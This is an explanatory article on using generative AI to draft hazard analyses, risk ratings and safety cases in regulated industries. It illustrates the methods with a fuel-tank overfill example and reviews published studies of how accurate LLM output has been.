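# Generative AI in regulated, safety-critical industries: reliability, trust and human oversight

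## What is generative AI used for in safety engineering?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code, images or designs. Safety engineers work out how a machine, plant or vehicle could harm people or its surroundings, and reduce that risk to a tolerable level. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation, medicines, process plants, machinery and road vehicles now use generative AI to draft hazard analyses, safety arguments, licence documents and code. They mostly use large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text.

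Generative AI appeals to safety engineers largely because it could save time and money. According to *Generative AI as a gap filler*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, companies develop new technology faster than safety engineers can evaluate and certify it, and the extra effort makes many products uneconomical. The institute proposes an LLM-based assistant for hazard analysis, safety requirements and test planning, but concedes that safety analyses must be thorough and reliable and that LLMs need more work before they are good enough. *Preliminary Findings of Practitioner's Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes* (O'Neil, Lock and colleagues, 2025), a study of engineers in the UK and the US, also reports numerous obstacles in early adoption.

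### A pump, a tank and four ways to find a hazard

In one example, a pump fills a fuel tank. A gauge measures the level, and a controller stops the pump when the tank is full. A separate high-level switch, called the trip, stops the pump if the controller does not.

The arrangement is ordinary, but its failure can be severe. On 11 December 2005, 250,000 litres of gasoline overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot in England. The vapour exploded, fire engulfed 20 tanks and 40 people were injured, though nobody died. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) notes that the level gauge did not work. It also notes that people had believed an overfill could at worst cause a fire inside the bund, the wall around a tank, and had not classed it as a major accident.

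Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers have several methods for it, and each examines the system from a different perspective.

| Method | Where the analyst starts | An entry for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | A guide word, such as "more", "less" or "no", and a quantity in the process | More level. Cause: gauge sticks and reads low. Consequence: fuel overflows and may ignite. Safeguard: high-level trip. Action: test the trip every six months. |
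| FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) | One component and one way it can fail | Level gauge sticks at a low reading. Local effect: controller keeps the pump running. System effect: overflow, unless the trip works. |
| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | A command, and the circumstances that make it unsafe | Controller does not command the pump to stop when the tank is full. |
| Fault tree | An unwanted event, traced back to its causes | Tank overflows if the pump keeps running when the tank is full AND the trip fails to stop it. |

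The STPA entry is an unsafe control action, which the *STPA Handbook* defines as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when needed, it is given when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. For the tank, a stop command that never arrives and one that arrives ten minutes late are both entries. The method also covers people and organisations. Elliott traced unsafe control actions at Buncefield to the supervisor's working arrangements and to how engineers had procured the trip.

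A fault tree works in the opposite direction from FMEA, starting with the event and reasoning back to its causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* describes this as a deductive method. The branches end in basic events, and *An introduction to fault tree analysis* gives the examples "flow sensor fails to indicate high flow" and "operator fails to respond". It also advises against events that leave out the failure mode. For the tank, "gauge fails" is too vague, because a gauge that reads too high stops the pump early and does no harm, while one that reads too low lets the pump keep running and flood the site.

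The tree can also be used to estimate how often the tank will overflow. If a gauge fault leaves the pump running once in ten years, and the trip fails on one demand in 500, the expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years, because both have to happen for the tank to overflow. *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one failure in ten demands as the typical figure for an operator, and one in a hundred as the best that exceptional care may achieve. If a person responding to an alarm replaced the trip and failed at the typical rate, the tank would be expected to overflow once in 100 years.

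The multiplication holds only if the two branches are independent. If the gauge and the trip share one sensor, a single fault defeats both, and the true frequency is once in ten years. A tree that omits this shared cause understates the frequency by a factor of 500. This is why safety engineers distinguish a wrong entry, which a reader can question, from a missed hazard, which is real but absent from the analysis.

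### Safety requirements and safety integrity levels

Engineers next turn the analysis into requirements. For the tank, one might read, "When the level reaches 95 per cent, the trip shall stop the pump within five seconds, and it shall fail on no more than one demand in 500." Stopping the pump is a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens. The limit on failures determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), a grade for how reliably it must work.

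The grades come from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The target depends on how often the function has to act. As Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains, a function in low demand mode acts no more than once a year, like a household smoke alarm. One in high demand mode acts more often, and one in continuous mode keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. The targets in the 2010 edition are these, with the upper end of each range excluded:

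| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip on the tank faces a demand once in ten years and may fail on no more than one demand in 500, or 2 × 10⁻³, so it needs SIL 2. In practice, engineers work backwards. They decide how often an overflow would be tolerable, divide that by the expected frequency of demands, and read off the required SIL. Layer of protection analysis extends the same calculation to several barriers. A task group of industry and regulators suggested it for fuel tanks after Buncefield, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The British authority for major accident hazards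 went further, concluding in a document from UKOPA (2025), the association of UK pipeline operators, that overfill protection below SIL 1 is unlikely to count as "high integrity" and that the protection should be fully automatic, to avoid common-cause failures from human error.

These figures all describe functions in operation, such as a trip, which can fail when a demand occurs. A hazard analysis faces no such demands, so "a SIL 2 hazard analysis" has no meaning, and neither does a SIL for the software that drafted it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard, states in a note that engineers may apply the document to a tool or another part of a safety function, but that doing so does not give the part a final SIL of its own.

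If a requirement reads 105 per cent where it should read 95, every trip that engineers build to it will fail on every demand, however good the hardware. The standard term for this, used in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, is a systematic failure. Such a failure has a definite cause, which people can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. IEC acknowledges in its draft that nobody can in general put a probability on such failures. It relies instead on rules about how people do the work, and lets a company claim the target figure if it has met all of them. Reliability figures therefore give least protection against errors such as a mistake in an AI-written requirement.

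### The safety case, the assessor and the regulator

The company then has to persuade other people that the tank is safe. Companies commonly do this with a safety case, which Habli and Morgan (2026) describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aerospace, nuclear and automotive companies have long used them. The top claim for the tank might be that the risk of an overflow is tolerable for gasoline, at this site and at this filling rate. Narrower claims support it: that the team has identified the causes of overflow, that the trip meets SIL 2, and that staff test it on schedule. Each claim needs evidence, such as the HAZOP record, failure data and maintenance logs. It is hard to show that the team has identified every cause, because a long list is weak evidence that none is missing.

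An independent assessor examines the work next. IEC's draft introduces minimum levels of independence for those who verify, validate, audit and assess, so that people do not check their own work. The work then goes to the regulator. A nuclear operator needs a licence, and an aircraft design needs a certificate. For a British fuel depot, the authority reads the operator's conclusions and may question whether they show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Assessors and regulators both work largely from documents written by others, so a cause that the HAZOP team missed can pass through every later stage unless the assessor or regulator thinks of it independently.

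### How a language model produces a draft

An LLM writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far. A program then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "the high-level trip shall stop the", the probabilities might be 70 per cent for "pump", 20 for "flow" and 10 for "filling".

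The program usually picks at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to one, which in this example gives about 91, 7 and 2 per cent. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most likely token, but answers can still change because of small rounding differences in the computation, a rewording of the question or an update to the model. Current models also write long reasoning before answering and can call other programs, such as a search engine or a calculator, but they still generate those steps one token at a time.

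This variation matters in a hazard analysis because one run may list the shared sensor as a cause of overflow and the next may omit it, with equal fluency. Zafar (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, says such use requires careful human oversight because of this nondeterminism. An engineer can run the question ten times and merge the lists, which can help. But a cause that the model rarely produces may be missing from all ten lists, since the runs share the same training.

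Variation is distinct from error, since a model can give the same false answer every time. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no support in the sources, such as a relief valve that appears in the draft but not on the drawing, or a clause number that is not in the standard. Hallucinations arise because a token's probability reflects patterns in text, and nothing in the basic procedure compares the sentence with the plant. Fraunhofer IKS's *Digital Signal Processing Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (DSgenAI)* states that there is fundamentally no guarantee of correct or helpful results.

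Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual countermeasure. A search program searches a chosen collection, such as the site's drawings, procedures and past incident reports, for passages relevant to the question. It adds them to the model's input with an instruction to answer from them, usually with citations. The input then includes the actual trip setting, and the engineer can check the answer against the cited page. Fraunhofer IKS reports that in initial results this noticeably improved the hazards and requirements its systems produced. The search may still return an outdated drawing, or the model may cite a real page that does not support the sentence. Citations also help the engineer check only what the draft contains, so if no document in the collection mentions the shared sensor, there is no citation to follow.

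### Drafting, reviewing and controlling

People use generative AI in three roles in safety-critical industries. First, it can draft engineering work. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Assistant*, for example, automates parts of hazard and risk analysis and the derivation of safety requirements. Researchers have begun to test such drafting, and *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared LLM output with the work of experienced engineers. Second, generative AI can help regulators review what companies submit. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration introduced Elsa, an LLM-based assistant for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. Third, it can control equipment. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, presented in March 2025, turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into robot movements.

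What follows is mainly about drafting and review, and it discusses control only where a rule or an argument concerns both. Standards bodies classify these uses slightly differently. ISO/IEC's technical report covers AI inside a safety function (an AI trip on the tank), conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment (an ordinary trip behind an AI pump controller), and AI that helps to design safety functions (an LLM that drafts the trip's requirements). It does not cover review by a regulator.

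*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, ranks AI within a safety function as highly critical and AI used in development as less critical. The ranking is reasonable if someone finds the mistakes, because people can correct a draft before anyone depends on it, whereas a safety trip has only seconds to act.

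In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026), a lecturer at the University of York, agrees that direct control could be extremely dangerous and says that any move towards it should be slow. He has a deeper objection to AI drafting, because he thinks hazard analysis and safety cases are valuable for helping people discover things that nobody knew before. He argues that the resulting hazard lists and fault trees "are not the point", and that no one can tell from the documents alone how much their makers learned. For example, a team that debates how a tank could overflow may notice that the gauge and the trip share a sensor, which it might miss if it only approved a finished table. Its members will then remember the shared sensor when somebody later proposes to change the wiring.

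Fraunhofer IKS expects the opposite effect, with engineers free to concentrate on more complex applications. Which view is right depends on what engineers do with the time they save and whether the draft contains causes they would have overlooked. Alexander argues from experience, without measurements, but identifies a drawback that a comparison of finished documents would miss.

### What it means to trust a tool

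The trust that matters in safety work is reliance justified by evidence for a stated task. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper on LLMs in the engineering of safety-critical systems, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn of both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. An engineer who accepts an AI-written HAZOP because it reads well is over-relying on the tool. Rejecting a tool that has done well in sound tests on that same task is unwarranted, and may leave a hazard unfound.

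High scores on public tests, protection of customers' data and contracts with other firms in the industry may be good reasons for confidence in an AI product or its supplier, but they don't show how often the model overlooks a cause of overflow in a fuel tank. A company also can't safely assume that a model that does well on one task will do well on the next. Alexander calls the technology "jagged-edged" because people find it very hard to tell which tasks it does well and which it does badly.

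The stated task therefore has to be narrow. If an engineer asks an LLM to copy a finished HAZOP into a new template, she can compare the two tables cell by cell, and after enough error-free results she has grounds to rely on the tool for that task. If she asks the same model whether the HAZOP is complete, she has no second table to check the answer against. Thomas and Wagner sort uses of LLMs by how autonomously the model acts, how much its output affects the system, and how observable the resulting artefact is. The two requests differ most in observability, and evidence from the copying task doesn't support the model's answer about completeness.

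## How good are AI-written hazard analyses and safety arguments?

Researchers usually test AI-written hazard analyses by giving a model a description of a system, then comparing its output with an expert analysis or asking experts to judge it. In these tests, LLMs have produced useful entries quickly. But a model working alone also produces many entries that experts reject, and it often misjudges how serious a risk is.

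The earliest figures are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 Diemert and Weber used ChatGPT to support an STPA of several versions of a water heater, and found useful information in 64 per cent of its responses. Charalampidou and colleagues later found that an expert needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied ChatGPT to automatic emergency braking and to a system that manages electricity demand. Prompts written for STPA made the results more relevant, but the results remained less comprehensive.

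The literature has grown quickly since then. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026. In 26 of them the authors discussed the idea without fully implementing it, and many of the others tested small or public examples. The failures that recur in this work fall into four groups, which look like this for the fuel tank:

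| Failure | Example | What a reviewer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | The draft relies on a relief valve that the tank does not have | The drawing shows no valve |
| Generic entry | "Operator error may cause overflow. Train operators." | The entry is true of almost any tank, so there is nothing to correct |
| Missed hazard | The gauge and the trip share a sensor, and the draft does not mention it | Nothing |
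| Misjudged risk | The draft rates an overflow as a minor spill | A plausible rating, which the reviewer must work out again |

### Wrong and generic entries

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on wrong entries. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each had to write a complete HAZOP worksheet from one standard prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram (a drawing of a plant's pipes, vessels and instruments). All four scored above 86 per cent for text similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid in meaning.

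The two scores can differ this much because a false entry may use nearly the same words as a true one. For the tank, "Gauge reads low, fuel overflows" is a real scenario, but "Gauge reads high, fuel overflows" is false because the pump would stop early. The false entry would still get almost full marks on a measure that counts shared words, so a company should not accept text similarity as evidence that an AI-written worksheet is sound.

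Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37 per cent of them were valid, the highest share for any model, an engineer would keep about 13 and discard 21. The cheapest model cost about one US cent per worksheet, so almost all the cost of such an analysis is the engineer's time.

Lee and colleagues also found that the models' safeguards relied heavily on procedures. For the tank, that would mean telling the operator to watch the level, whereas an engineer might specify an automatic trip. Such advice fits any plant and is easy to accept, but it is weak protection, given HSE's typical figure of one operator failure in ten demands.

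Errors of method are harder to notice than errors of fact. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write two accident scenarios in which a tube ruptures in a nuclear reactor's steam generator. The model then used IDHEAS-ECA, a human reliability assessment method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to analyse how the operators might fail. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

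The scenarios were technically coherent, although two of the pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. The analysis was much weaker. It lacked the timeline, the task analysis and the account of how the event unfolds, all of which the method requires. It treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as two separate opportunities for failure, although analysts commonly model them as one because each affects the other. It also used terms from other methods and named "dominant" failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability.

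The experts objected that the listed failures were at the wrong level of detail for the method, not that they were incorrect. A reviewer who knew reactors well but had never used IDHEAS-ECA might have approved the analysis. The study tested one model on one type of accident and gave it no plant data or procedures, so the result is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. Hildebrandt and Arigi concluded that LLMs could help with scenarios and preliminary analysis but were not ready for formal work.

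Seldon came to a similar view after comparing LLM-written hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. She judged them on relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles, and thought the models could help with documentation, traceability and passing knowledge between people.

### Missed hazards

The review by Gangopadhyay and colleagues lists missed rare hazards as a recurring problem. LLMs also seem to have difficulty with hazards that arise from interactions. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA and a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) analysis without help. FRAM examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause trouble. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and kept to the requested format better, but neither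 model applied systems thinking or followed up on its answers to earlier prompts.

The lack of follow-up is a serious fault in STPA because each step depends on the one before. If a model names the shift supervisor as a controller in one answer but drops the supervisor in the next, the finished table will contain no unsafe control actions for that person. An analyst who steers the conversation can put the supervisor back. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025) worked with the same two chatbots in this way.

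*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models recognised the danger almost every time a single reading exceeded its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was below its limit. In a tank, for example, the level might be at 90 per cent, the filling rate just under its maximum and the inlet valve closing as slowly as its tolerance allows. Each value is acceptable, but the combination may leave too little time to stop the flow. The study tested older models on monitoring sensor readings, so its result only suggests that the same weakness would appear in a written hazard analysis.

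However, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of research, describes work by Xu, who used structured prompts to have ChatGPT list failure modes for products such as electric scooters and car seats. ChatGPT listed some accurate failure modes that the human analysts had missed. A model that misses many failure modes can therefore still be worth consulting, provided it finds some that the team misses.

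This also complicates the tests, because there is no complete list of hazards to check a model's answers against. If a model lists a real cause of overflow that the experts overlooked, a comparison with the experts' list counts it as an error. The comparison also misses any cause that both the model and the experts overlooked.

### Misjudged risk

After listing the hazards, engineers have to rate them. The largest test of 2026 models on this step concerns cars. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding, or into QM, a category below A for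 events that need only ordinary quality management.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed in industrial projects. All involve the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that it should not, but the road, weather, speeds and traffic vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 1,000 of the cases, with three solved examples in each prompt.

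The models first had to describe the event, the harm and the people at risk. Another LLM scored these descriptions against the engineers' own, and Wu and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Certified engineers also scored 180 of the outputs, and their scores closely matched the LLM's. Every model scored above 0.95 for the people at risk, but the input already names the other road users. No model scored above 0.2 for the chain of events that leads to the harm.

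Many of the low marks came from generic descriptions. In one case the engineers described a car on a downhill urban road colliding with a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a rear-end collision on a straight urban road. The scenario that Wu and colleagues print does not mention the slope, so the model may have lost some marks for omitting details that only the engineers knew.

The models then had to supply the ratings, which Wu and colleagues scored by macro-F1. The F1 score for each grade combines the share of the model's uses of that grade that were right with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 averages these scores across all grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1. For comparison, the researchers wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity to any event that involves a pedestrian or a cyclist. They tried each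 model with two styles of prompt, for 18 set-ups in total.

| Rating | Simple rules | Best LLM set-up | LLM set-ups that the rules beat, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 |
| Resulting ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 |

These scores are poor, and people find the task less ambiguous than the scores might suggest. Two engineers who independently reviewed the reference answers agreed about 90 per cent of the time, although it is easier to agree on existing answers than to write new ones.

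Much of the error came from the controllability ratings. In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 kilometres an hour and a vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that a driver could easily avoid the collision, which gave ASIL B. The model gave the worst controllability rating, which gave ASIL D. Overrating a hazard like this would cost the manufacturer money, but underrating one could lead to deaths, because engineers write no safety requirement for an event rated QM.

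The models underrated hazards much more often when Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning before answering. The share of ASIL A, B and C cases that they rated as QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. Yet the same prompt more than doubled one model's plain accuracy, from 24 to 53 per cent, so choosing a prompt by accuracy alone would have favoured the more dangerous one. The model's accuracy probably rose because QM is common in the data and the model chose it more often.

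Results for FMEA look better. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) compared FMEA tables that general-purpose LLMs drafted from diagrams of several automotive systems with answers that an experienced engineer had validated. The models were 92 per cent accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and between 70 and 90 per cent accurate at rating severity, occurrence and detectability. Poor diagrams made the output markedly worse, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure.

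Extracting signals, unlike assigning ratings, is close to copying, and an engineer can check the results against the diagram. If the 70 to 90 per cent accuracy applies to each rating separately, and the errors are independent, all three ratings would be right in only 34 to 73 per cent of rows. The figure is hard to compare directly with the scores for cars, since plain accuracy is a more lenient measure than macro-F1. Wu and colleagues' result deserves more weight for now because it rests on 1,000 cases from real projects.

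### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

Safety work also includes calculations, and anyone can now program these by "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an LLM in ordinary language and using the code without studying it. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) tested this for building sites by having an LLM write 150 requests in the voices of a safety manager, a foreman and a worker, then sending each to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 450 scripts, 384 ran without crashing, but 174 of those (45.3 per cent) broke US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules without any sign of a problem.

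One foreman asked for a tool to check whether scaffold planks would hold two men. The resulting script assumed that each man weighed 180 pounds and that a plank could bear 500 pounds. It reported that the planks were safe because the combined load was 360 pounds, but OSHA requires scaffolding to bear four times the intended load, here 1,440 pounds. Another script approved entry into a ten-foot-deep trench without protection against collapse, which the rules forbid in that type of soil.

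A third script gave the right result by luck. It checked a guardrail by comparing the rail's strength with the weight of a hypothetical worker instead of the 200 pounds that OSHA requires. The rail failed only because the worker was heavy. The script would have passed the same rail with a lighter worker, so a tester who tried only the first example would have missed the error.

Models whose code ran more often did not necessarily write correct code more often. GPT-4o-mini's scripts ran most often, at 94.7 per cent, but 56.3 per cent of those that ran broke the rules, the highest share of any model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's scripts crashed far more often, but only 35.3 per cent of those that ran broke the rules.

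The overall figure is rough because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the scripts from its own knowledge of the regulations, without consulting the text. Two people checked 90 of its judgements and largely agreed, but they were software developers, not safety specialists. Uddin also told the models to fill in missing values themselves and not to ask the user, so the study doesn't measure how often they would invent a value unprompted. All three models were small and cheap, and Uddin chose them because a site worker might well use them. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the plank and trench examples, which Uddin checked against the regulations, show that a script with such a mistake can look like a working tool to the person using it.

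### What structured prompting improves

The simplest way to use an LLM for hazard analysis is to describe the system and ask for a list of hazards. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from Fraunhofer IKS, argues that the answers are inconsistent in form, hard to trace to the input and hard to review. The institute's tool divides the work into three phases. First, the model turns the engineer's short description into a set of requirements, which the engineer corrects. Next, it proposes hazards from the corrected requirements, guided by categories from the standards, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant items. Finally, the model suggests ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and the tool uses them to calculate safety integrity levels.

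Early correction matters because one false assumption can make all the later analysis wrong. For example, the model's first draft for the tank might include "the trip shall use its own sensor". An engineer who reads that line may remember that the trip and the gauge share a sensor, and can correct it before the model bases any hazards on it. The last phase needs the most care because it requires the kind of rating that models got wrong in Wu and colleagues' test.

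Fraunhofer IKS argues that engineers can check structured output faster than long prose and compare versions of it more easily, and that explicit review points show them where they must confirm or correct the result. Its article gives no measurements of these benefits.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a stricter version for STPA. The model proposes the controllers and their commands. An ordinary program then creates an empty slot for each combination of a command and one of the four ways a command can be unsafe, and the model must fill every slot or explain why it does not apply. The tank's controller has two commands, to start and stop the pump, so it gets eight slots, including one for a stop command that comes too late, which the model therefore cannot skip.

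But the program creates slots only for controllers that the model has named. The slots help prevent gaps in the analysis of those controllers, but they don't prevent the model from missing a controller entirely. If the model leaves out the supervisor who plans the deliveries, the table will look complete without covering the supervisor, whose working arrangements were part of what went wrong at Buncefield.

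The choice of model also affects the results. Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool with five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The researchers did not establish how many of these were correct, so the longer list may contain more real hazards, more padding or both.

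Specific instructions had a clearer effect. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations and overconfident verdicts, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 without special instructions and 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A list of 21 principles written for safety analysis, such as not fabricating sources and making every constraint measurable, raised it to 1.85. The tool also automatically checks for vague words such as "adequate" and "timely", which should catch some generic entries.

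This kind of structure is different from asking a model to think at length. Tetteh and colleagues' slots and checks limit what the model can leave out, whereas Wu and colleagues' prompt for written reasoning made most ratings worse. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches for a portable water production system, using multi-step prompts, worked examples and written reasoning. Experts on the system reviewed the result for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues present the method as support for the early stages of a HAZOP and advise caution beyond that.

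Expert feedback can improve a draft further, but it makes the result harder to interpret. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) used ChatGPT to analyse the risks of motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. Experts reviewed each draft and sent corrections to the model. After these rounds, the analyses agreed completely with the reference for all four machines, and the average rating for time saved was 4.95 out of 5.

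Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioners. Iyenghar uses the name to warn about output that looks correct without real problem-solving behind it. The warning applies to the study's own main result, because expert corrections will bring a draft closer to an expert reference whatever the model contributed. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT can incorporate corrections, but much weaker evidence about its use on a new machine, for which no reference exists.

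### Safety arguments

Besides listing hazards, a safety case has to argue from the evidence to its claim. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence that LLMs can help make that argument. They began because people in certification were talking about generating safety cases automatically.

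Graydon and Lehman found 14 works. Some proposed using LLMs to write all or part of an argument. Others proposed using them to find defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. If the claim is that the tank's trip meets SIL 2, a defeater might be that the failure data come from a different type of switch. A few proposed using LLMs to translate parts of an argument into formal logic or a similar notation. Only eight described any study of whether the idea worked, and Graydon and Lehman found none of those studies convincing.

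Some researchers tested the model's knowledge of notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing the notation is not enough to make a good safety argument. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. One team asked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and reported that the model completely identified more than half of them. But the examples in such studies came from papers published before the models were trained, so a model may have been repeating text from its training data. They were also small academic examples that leave out much of what real certification requires. Studies that compared several models or prompts had the same weakness, since they too measured the output against something a person had written.

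Graydon and Lehman also noted that nobody had compared engineers using an LLM with engineers using a good checklist of common defeaters, who might do as well. They doubted that an LLM would save much, because thinking takes most of the effort in a safety argument and an LLM may save only the typing. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and they saw a need for experiments on how well people do it. They concluded that the tools were still experimental and that the studies had not shown them to be effective.

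Graydon and Lehman's criticisms of the studies are strong, and they do not depend on the pair's broader view that LLMs merely reproduce patterns from their training data. Their claim that nobody can automate the thinking is less well supported, because they argue for it but do not test it, and the weak studies do not settle whether it is true.

Other work only partly meets their objections. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a new safety case by hand for the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move, then had an LLM recreate it. Because the case was new, the model was less likely to have seen it in training. However, they also gave the model the sixteen documents they had produced while writing it, so people had already done most of the thinking. They concluded that combining human expertise with LLMs is promising.

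Their own hazard analysis shows a problem with treating human work as the standard. They looked for malfunctions by combining each function with the single guide word "wrongly", as in "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". The resulting list omits predictions that are correct but arrive too late, so an LLM that matched it perfectly would omit them too.

Two later papers confirm that the gap remains. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) reports that LLM-written safety cases link their claims and evidence in a different pattern from human ones, but this does not show which are sounder. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) notes that researchers have focused on generating fragments of safety cases and have not systematically evaluated their quality.

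For now, using LLMs to search for defeaters looks safer than using them to write safety arguments. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found several teams using LLMs as critics. An engineer can consider each proposed doubt separately, and a poor suggestion wastes a few minutes, whereas a poor argument that reads well can persuade an assessor that a dangerous tank is safe. The danger in using an LLM as a critic is that the engineer assumes a short list of doubts is complete.

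### How far the older figures still apply

Published research lags behind new models. Lee and colleagues published their HAZOP test in February 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. An engineer choosing a tool today can't rely on their 19 to 37 per cent, or Uddin's 45.3 per cent, as an estimate for a current model.

Stronger models do better on at least some of this work. Tetteh and colleagues also had their tool analyse itself, to see whether it would raise hazards such as unrecorded model calls or a silent change of model version. The analyses by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 touched on all eight of the researchers' principles for governing such tools, while those by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini touched on three. The researchers counted these with a keyword search, so the result reflects the range of topics, not the quality of the analysis.

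Risk ratings have been harder to improve. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.261 for the ASIL, GLM-5.1 0.260 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a lighter model, 0.259. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.208. If general ability were the main obstacle, the larger DeepSeek model should have done better than the lighter one. The models may instead have lacked knowledge of how experienced engineers apply the rating scales, which three examples can hardly convey. In that case, a company could improve the ratings by giving the model the company's written rules and past decisions. This explanation is tentative because the test covered a single malfunction and newer models have come out since.

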